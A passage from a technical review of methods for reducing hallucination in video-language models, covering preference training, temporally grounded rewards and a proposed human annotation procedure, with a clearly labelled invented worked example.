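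All of the paper's hallucination tests use images, so the results don't show whether the models made fewer false claims about videos. The faithfulness scale used for labelling covers objects, their attributes and the relations between them, but not order, duration or repetition, so a rater could follow it carefully and still ignore that an answer describes two events in the wrong order.

#### Written feedback

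Ji and colleagues compared ordinary preference training with a method that uses written feedback. They trained Qwen2-VL-7B and measured its score on the VideoChatGPT test of detailed answers.

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 3.01 |
| DPO on ordinary preference pairs | 3.03 |
| DPO on pairs made with written feedback | 3.29 |
| Reinforcement learning on ordinary pairs | 3.02 |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs made with written feedback | 3.05 |

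The written feedback enters training indirectly, through preference pairs made by models. Ji and colleagues trained a feedback model on critiques and refinements from people and commercial models. The feedback model commented on new responses, and the original model used the comments to rewrite them. Each rewrite and the response it replaced formed a preference pair.

The feedback model seems to matter. When it guided the rewriting, the resulting model won 63.8% of comparisons with the original on video questions, as judged by Gemini 1.5 Pro. When the original model criticised its own answers instead, the resulting model won only 39.6%.

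DPO with written feedback gained 0.28, compared with 0.02 from ordinary pairs, but reinforcement learning with the same kind of feedback gained only 0.04. Written feedback alone therefore doesn't explain the improvement. The difference may be because DPO trains directly on the rewritten text, whereas reinforcement learning uses it only through a reward model. The test measures the quality of detailed answers and gives no hallucination rate.

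#### Preference pairs with wrong times or wrong order

Other researchers make the time evidence part of the training. Zeng, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Factorized Learning for Temporally Grounded Video-Language Models*, have the model mark the relevant interval before it answers. The model gives every frame $t$ a match $m_t$ between 0 and 1, and the probability of an interval from frame $s$ to frame $e$ is

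$$p(s,e) = \prod_{t \text{ inside}} m_t \prod_{t \text{ outside}} (1 - m_t).$$

Suppose four frames have match scores of 0.1, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.2. An interval's probability is the product of the scores of the frames inside it and one minus the scores of the frames outside it. The interval covering frames 2 and 3 therefore has a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.52, and the one covering frames 3 and 4 has a probability of 0.03. Training adds the logarithm of the interval's probability to the log-probability of the words. It can then favour a response with the right words and the right interval over one with the right words but the wrong interval. Ordinary DPO can enforce this preference only through the text.

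A program makes the rejected responses by adding errors to either the timing or the wording of a good response. Zeng and colleagues report better location of events and better answers, but they don't claim in their abstract that hallucination fell.

Vani, Jena and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Synthetic Preference Data for Enhancing Temporal Understanding of Video-LLMs*, focus on the order of scenes. They take videos with scene descriptions and shuffle or reverse the scenes. GPT-4o-mini writes a question and a good answer from the descriptions in their true order. Its answer to the same question from the altered order becomes the rejected one.

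This method produces realistic errors cheaply, but GPT-4o-mini works from text descriptions of scenes, so a mistake in one can end up in the chosen answer. If the question doesn't depend on the order that changed, the rejected answer may also be correct. In the published example, the rejected answer is about twice as long as the chosen one. If that pattern is common, a model could learn to prefer short answers.

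Vani and colleagues trained the model LLaVA-Hound with DPO on these pairs and report gains on seven benchmarks, including about five points on the Perception Test. These benchmarks test video understanding, and a better score doesn't show how often the model invents events in a free-form description.

The same paper tests a second method, in which the model answers from frames with lower resolution or distorted colours, and this answer becomes the rejected one. Zeng and colleagues warn that when damaged video is used this way, the rejected answer is sometimes as good as the chosen one, or better.

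#### Rewards for finding the right time

*TimeLens* and *TimeLens2* do not use preference pairs. They reward a model for returning correct time intervals. For *TimeLens*, models relabelled the training videos. Its smaller model, trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, raised the average IoU on the corrected Charades set from 39.3% to 48.8%.

IoU has a drawback as a reward, because it is zero for every interval that misses the event. If the event lasts from 14 to 24 seconds, a guess of 25–35 and a guess of 200–210 score the same. Zhu and colleagues add a second reward,

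$$R = \exp\left(-\frac{W}{\text{length of the true event}}\right),$$

where $W$ measures how far the claimed time would have to move to match the true time. For two intervals of equal length, $W$ is simply the distance between their starts. The first guess is 11 seconds off and gets exp(−11/10) = 0.33, while the second is 186 seconds off and gets almost nothing. The model can therefore learn that the first guess was better.

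Zhu and colleagues trained three models with this reward and their staged labels, and the models gained between 13.0 and 18.1 points of IoU, averaged over seven benchmarks. The best model averaged 48.0%, so its intervals still often fit poorly. When a model finds the right moment, raters have something to check, but the model may still describe that moment wrongly, which these benchmarks don't test.

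| Training data | Who or what made the labels | Hallucination in video measured? |
|---|---|---|
| MM-RLHF | people | no, only in images |
| Ji and colleagues, ordinary pairs | people and models | no |
| Ji and colleagues, written feedback | models, guided by feedback from people and models | no |
| Zeng and colleagues | a program that altered good responses | no drop claimed |
| Vani and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | no, video understanding |
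| *TimeLens* and *TimeLens2* | models | no, location of events |

The human labels from 2026 that do concern false claims about video are used mainly to test models. For *VidOmni-Bench* (2026), at least two people judged every sentence in long video descriptions, marked the wrong words and classified the errors. The researchers audited every batch of 100 descriptions and returned batches that fell short. Such labels could also train a model, as the M-HalDetect spans did for images. If the model were tested on videos not used in training, this would show more directly than any of the experiments above whether the labels reduce hallucination.

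### A procedure for checking video

Annotating video carefully takes a long time. For *DataVista* (2026), a test about videos that present data, annotators watched every video in full and spent one to two hours on each. The finished set has about seven questions per video, or roughly 8 to 17 minutes of work per question before review.

The projects differ in what they show a second person. The reviewers for *CineMME* could see the earlier annotations, which saves time but makes it easy to accept a plausible mistake. For *X-Stream* (2026), workers saw an answer and an explanation already filled in, but had to inspect the relevant part of the video before comparing them. They corrected 25.6% of the items, so they didn't approve everything, but that figure doesn't measure how many errors they missed. Hiding the times from the earlier annotations, as *TimeLens* did, is safer for measuring agreement.

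The following procedure adapts the one for images, using steps from these projects and the two records proposed above. The benefit of the full procedure is untested.

1. Remove questions that a model can answer from the text alone. *DataVista* used Gemini 3 Flash for this.
2. Give the rater the full video and, separately, the frames that the model received. Play the sound only if the model also had it.
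3. Have the rater watch the whole video once before reading the response.
4. For each claim, have the rater mark every interval that decides it. For "never", "only" and counts, the rater searches the whole video.
5. Record one verdict for the claim and another for any time that the response gives.
6. Record whether the model's frames are enough to decide the claim.
7. Have a second rater mark a sample without seeing the first rater's times. A third person settles disagreements, and the project drops items that remain unclear, as *VERHallu* did.

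#### One item from start to finish

In an invented example, a model receives one frame every ten seconds from a silent 90-second video. It responds, "A woman fills a kettle and then takes two mugs from the shelf. A cat crosses the floor once and makes her laugh. She never opens the refrigerator."

| Claim | Deciding time | Verdict | Are the frames enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| She fills a kettle | 0:20–0:31 | supported | yes, at 0:20 and 0:30 |
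| She takes two mugs from the shelf | 0:05–0:12 | supported | yes, at 0:10 |
| The kettle comes before the mugs | both intervals above | contradicted | yes |
| The cat crosses the floor once | 0:48–0:52 and 1:15–1:18 | contradicted, it crosses twice | no, they show only the first crossing |
| The cat makes her laugh | 0:48–0:54 | cannot be determined, she is also looking at her phone | no |
| She never opens the refrigerator | 0:34–0:36 | contradicted | no |

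The model made three false claims. Better use of its frames could have prevented only the error about the order. The model could have avoided the other two by not making claims about moments its frames didn't show.

A rater who corrects everything would write that the cat crosses twice and that the woman briefly opens the refrigerator. Both statements are true, but training on them would reward the model for reporting events missing from its input. For this model, a better response to label as chosen is: "A woman takes two mugs from the shelf and then fills a kettle. A cat crosses the floor." It corrects the order and keeps only what the frames support.

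Training on many pairs that use the shorter version could teach the model to leave things out. If the project can sample one frame per second, the model will receive frames showing the second crossing and the open refrigerator. The full correction is then suitable for training, and the rater's intervals show which frames to add.
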